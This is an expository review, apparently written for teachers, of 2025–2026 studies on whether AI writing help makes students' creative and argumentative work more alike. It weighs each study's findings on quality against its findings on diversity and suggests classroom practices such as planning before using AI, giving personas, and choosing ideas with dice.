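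The first row of the table understates how much AI explanations made people's answers alike. People in that group wrote their metaphors before GPT-4o suggested anything, so their metaphors were unlikely to become more alike. But the raters judged the metaphor and explanation together. When Dong and Yakura compared those whole answers, they found that AI explanations had made them more alike, by at least as much as AI ideas had. Among native speakers, AI explanations therefore involved the same tradeoff, raising both ratings and similarity.

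Dong and Yakura attribute this to a common style. That may be right, but the explanations could also be similar because they share ideas. One student might compare a boring class to a delayed flight and another to a broken lift, and both might accept the explanation that time seemed to stop. GPT-4o's explanations were also meant to be two or three sentences long. If people working alone wrote less, length could account for some of the similarity.

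In the appendix, the prompt for second-language writers in the explanation group also tells GPT-4o to suggest metaphors. This is probably a misprint, because these writers' metaphors stayed nearly as varied as unaided ones. But if GPT-4o did receive that prompt, this group did not test explanations alone.

AI ideas mainly improved the weaker answers. Among native speakers, the score for novelty and surprise rose by 7.5 points near the bottom of the range and 4.5 near the top. Among second-language writers, only about the lowest fifth improved on this score. The quality of a class's work would therefore become more even, with fewer poor metaphors but not many more excellent ones.

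### Composing in one's first language

Second-language writers with AI could talk to GPT-4o in English or in their own language, and 84 of 228 chose their own. GPT-4o then translated their answers, which they could edit. Across the two AI groups, the average similarity of metaphors was 0.442 for native English speakers, 0.427 for second-language writers who used English, and 0.421 for those who used their own language.

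Dong and Yakura recommend using one's first language as an easy way to preserve diversity, though they call the evidence directional. The evidence is weaker than their statistically significant result suggests, because that test compares people who used their own language with native English speakers. The relevant comparison is between second-language writers who used their first language and those who didn't, and that gap is only 0.006 on a measure with an SD of about 0.12. The evidence is also weaker because the writers chose which language to use.

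In one combination, second-language writers who used their own language and got only explanations from GPT-4o had higher ratings and more varied metaphors than those without AI. But this result comes from a few dozen people, and the comparison again leaves out the explanations.

A teacher could have every student hand in a central idea before opening a chatbot. Multilingual students could also write their first notes in whichever language they prefer. The benefit may turn out to be small, but both steps take little effort.

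### One person in an AI writing chain

In the metaphor experiment, every writer could still decide what to submit. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, tested what happens when AI does most of the work and a person contributes at only one point. Each short story was planned, drafted, and then reviewed and revised twice. In four conditions, people did one of these jobs and GPT-4 Turbo did the others. For comparison, other stories were written entirely by AI or entirely by people, with a different person at each stage.

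In all, 333 people contributed, and 227 others rated the stories' creativity from 1 to 7. Diversity is the distance between stories from the same group on the same prompt.

| What people did | Diversity of the final stories |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.19 (average of draft and revisions) |
| Reviewed | 0.21 |
| Wrote the draft | 0.28 |
| Planned | 0.36 |
| Revised | 0.40 |
| Everything | 0.53 (average of draft and revisions) |

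(The paper's text once gives the figure for revising as the one for reviewing.)

Stories written entirely by AI averaged 5.10 for creativity, and those written entirely by people averaged 4.35. Among the four conditions that mixed human and AI work, the final stories scored highest with a human reviewer, averaging 5.33, but they were hardly more varied than the stories written entirely by AI. The stories with human revisers were the most varied of the four but scored lowest for creativity, at 4.54.

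Planning, drafting and revising each raised diversity above the all-AI level, but none of the four roles significantly changed creativity.

Li and colleagues favour human planning because it added variety while preserving "AI-level creativity". The evidence that creativity stayed at that level is thin. Each condition had only 21 to 24 complete chains, and the final stories with human plans did not differ significantly in creativity from all-AI or all-human stories, so their true score could be near either.

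A plausible reason why plans have a lasting effect is that AI revision tends to keep the plot. A language model labelled the changes made at each stage. By those labels, GPT-4 Turbo mostly reworded or elaborated on what was already there, while human writers more often removed parts of the plot or turned them into something else. An unusual plan can therefore survive several rounds of AI revision, whereas a person who writes a draft from an AI plan starts with a plot much like everyone else's.

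AI revision made the stories more alike, by 0.04 after a human plan and 0.08 after a human draft. But in the all-human chains, revision made them more alike by 0.11, so some of the lost variety may come from revision itself. Few teachers would object to losing variety because revision brought a story back to the assigned subject. In one all-human chain, the draft was about a young man asleep on a bench, far from that subject. The next person turned the scene into an AI waking up for the first time, which fitted the prompt, and the creativity score rose from 3.75 to 5.75.

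GPT-4 Turbo is an old model, and the researchers ran it with little randomness. When they increased the randomness, its stories varied more, but still less than people's.

Teachers could apply this by requiring a written plan before any use of AI. In the experiment, the plan gave AI a better starting point, but AI still wrote the whole story. Students who did the same would practise planning but not writing.

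### One assistant or two

Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026), in *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, left the writing to people and varied the AI comments they received. In the writing part of the study, 247 people each wrote an argumentative essay and a creative one, with about five minutes for each. Some had no AI. Others got suggestions of up to 50 words from one general assistant, either Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2.

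The remaining participants had both assistants, each with its own job. For the argumentative essay, one raised counterarguments while the other checked logic and evidence. For the creative essay, one focused on imagination and voice, and the other on craft and structure.

Using one AI assistant raised essay quality by 0.33 points on a scale from 1 to 5, and using two raised it by 0.23. The published tests imply a standard deviation of about 0.35, so both gains are large, at roughly 0.95 and 0.67 standard deviations. The difference between the two gains was not statistically significant.

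To measure diversity, Kumar and colleagues had a language model extract three to five key points from each essay and compared the points' embeddings. Average similarity was 0.735 without AI, 0.748 with one assistant and 0.737 with two. The rise of 0.013 with one assistant was significant (*p* = 0.033). As in the Bocconi study, the average covers every pairing of points, so one more shared point raises it only slightly. If two essays have four points each, sharing one more identical point raises their average by about 0.017 (0.265 ÷ 16), so the observed rise is about what we would expect if most pairs of essays shared one extra point.

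People with two assistants wrote better essays with no detectable convergence, which comes close to meeting the test for a remedy. But the direct comparison between two assistants and one was not significant (*p* = 0.065), so the advantage of the second assistant is unproven. If it is real, it may come more from the assistants' separate roles than from their separate companies, because the people with one assistant were already divided between Claude and GPT-5.2, and their ideas still converged.

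The quality gains also depend on the grader. GPT-5.2, which was also one of the assistants, scored the essays. Its scores agreed fairly well with those of two people on 83 essays (correlations of 0.77 and 0.73), but a grader can rank essays sensibly and still be too generous to those written with AI. Dong and Yakura found a similar bias when they tried AI judges on the metaphors in their study. Two of the three judges strongly favoured answers from the group with AI ideas, unlike the human raters.

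Exclusions may also have left the groups in Kumar and colleagues' study different in more than the help they got. The study recruited 419 people and excluded those who failed an attention check or wrote too little. Judging from the published tests, about 122 people remained in the group without AI, 66 in the group with one assistant and 59 in the group with two. If the groups started out equal in size, more than half of the people with AI were excluded, compared with about one in eight of those without it.

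Participants found one assistant more helpful than two, and those with two more often felt overwhelmed or confused. One participant complained that getting suggestions from both was distracting. A teacher could avoid some of this by having students finish a draft first, then ask one chatbot for objections and another for gaps in the evidence, though this version is untested.

### Short ideas and finished answers

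AI ideas made metaphors more alike, but they had little effect on diversity in a November 2026 study, *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*. Online participants wrote very short stories or proposed scientific hypotheses to explain, for example, why the stars might be disappearing one by one. When AI supplied the ideas and people did the writing, the hypotheses were more varied than unaided ones and the stories only slightly less varied. When people supplied the ideas and AI did the writing, both the hypotheses and the stories were less varied.

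The form of the ideas could explain the difference. In the metaphor experiment, GPT-4o gave people answers they could submit unchanged. Here the ideas were phrases of three to five words that people had to develop themselves, much as they had to interpret the Oblique Strategies cards.

In another experiment with GPT-5.4, the researchers offered people one kind of help with the hypotheses and let them decide whether to accept it. Each row of the table covers 50 people, including those who declined. The last three columns show scores relative to people who worked without AI, whose score is set to 1.

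| Help offered | Accepted it | Diversity | Quality | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A finished answer to copy | 50% | 0.84 | 1.24 | 0.60 |
| A draft to edit | 53% | 0.94 | 1.03 | 0.79 |
| Ideas only | 67% | 1.05 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

As AI supplied more of the answer, quality rose and diversity fell. Offering only ideas avoided the loss of diversity but also removed the gain in quality. The small differences could be due to chance, and people who accept help may differ from those who decline it. When the researchers instead assigned people to use the ideas, the estimated quality at the same rate of use was 1.05, so there may be a small benefit.

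Students can easily ask the AI for five short phrases instead of five paragraphs. Their work will then probably stay more varied but improve less.

### Different personas for different people

If AI gives everyone similar ideas, another remedy is to make the AI more varied. Wan and Kalman gave the AI ten invented personas, and the writers' stories did not measurably converge, but nobody rated the stories' quality. Plot ideas from the same persona had an average similarity of 87.4, roughly halfway between the averages for ideas from different personas and ideas from the original request. If a whole class used the same persona, about half of the gain in variety would therefore be lost.

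*Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* tested personas together with a mixture of models. In one check, people sorted batches of 20 hypotheses and counted the distinct ones in each batch.

| Source of the hypotheses | Different hypotheses out of 20 |
|---|---|
| People without AI | 7.5 |
| One model, no personas | 1.8 |
| Ten models with personas | 7.2 |
| People with ideas from one model | 7.7 |
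| People with ideas from ten models with personas | 8.5 |

The mixture made the largest difference when AI wrote the whole answer. It mattered much less when people did the writing, because they added enough variety themselves. In the main study, which used five models, the mixture also helped when AI finished a person's draft, raising diversity by 14% of the unaided level for hypotheses and 18% for stories. Most of the gain for hypotheses came from using several models. People also rated the quality of the answers in the main study, but the breakdown into personas and models covers only diversity.

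Personas don't always work this well. Dong and Yakura gave models the age, education, income, politics and first language of each of their real participants, then asked for metaphors. Every set of AI metaphors was less varied than every set by people, including people who had used AI ideas. The personas in the more successful studies had interests and tastes, such as "a crime novels enthusiast who lives in Washington D.C.", which suggest subjects to write about in a way that a household income of $35,000 doesn't. Dong and Yakura also used each model separately, so they didn't get any variety that mixing models might add.

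A teacher could hand out cards with a different persona on each, preferably one with strong interests. Better still, students could describe their own interests to the chatbot, which would bring in differences that already exist in the class.

### Lists and dice

The simplest change is to ask for several different answers at once. *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses* (Troshin and Fokkens, 2025) found that models gave more varied answers of comparable quality when asked for a list, or for one answer after another with the earlier ones in view. In a more elaborate method, *Verbalized Sampling*, the prompt asks the model to state a probability for each answer. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that this method does no better than asking for all the answers.

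These studies involved no writers, and a varied list of ideas doesn't guarantee that a class's essays will vary. If thirty students get the same ten ideas and all use the first, their essays will share one idea. If they choose at random, any two students have a 10% chance of choosing the same one.

*Gacha Decoding* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method based on random choice. To plan a story, the model first lists the decisions to make, such as the setting and main character. It then lists options for the setting, and a random number generator picks one. Next, the model lists characters who would suit that setting, and the generator picks again. This continues until the plan is complete.

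Geng and colleagues measured diversity only among answers that scored at least 95% of the average quality of ordinary answers. With Claude Opus 4.8, 128 replies to open-ended chat requests contained the equivalent of 10.6 different answers. When Claude made the "random" choices itself, the figure fell to 5.3, because it tended to pick options from the middle of its lists.

Students could do this with a die. They would ask a chatbot for six angles on the question, roll to choose one, ask for six examples that fit it, and roll again. Nobody has tested whether their essays would be as good as those written with ordinary AI help. Students would have to accept each roll, because much of the variety would disappear if they kept rolling until a familiar idea came up.
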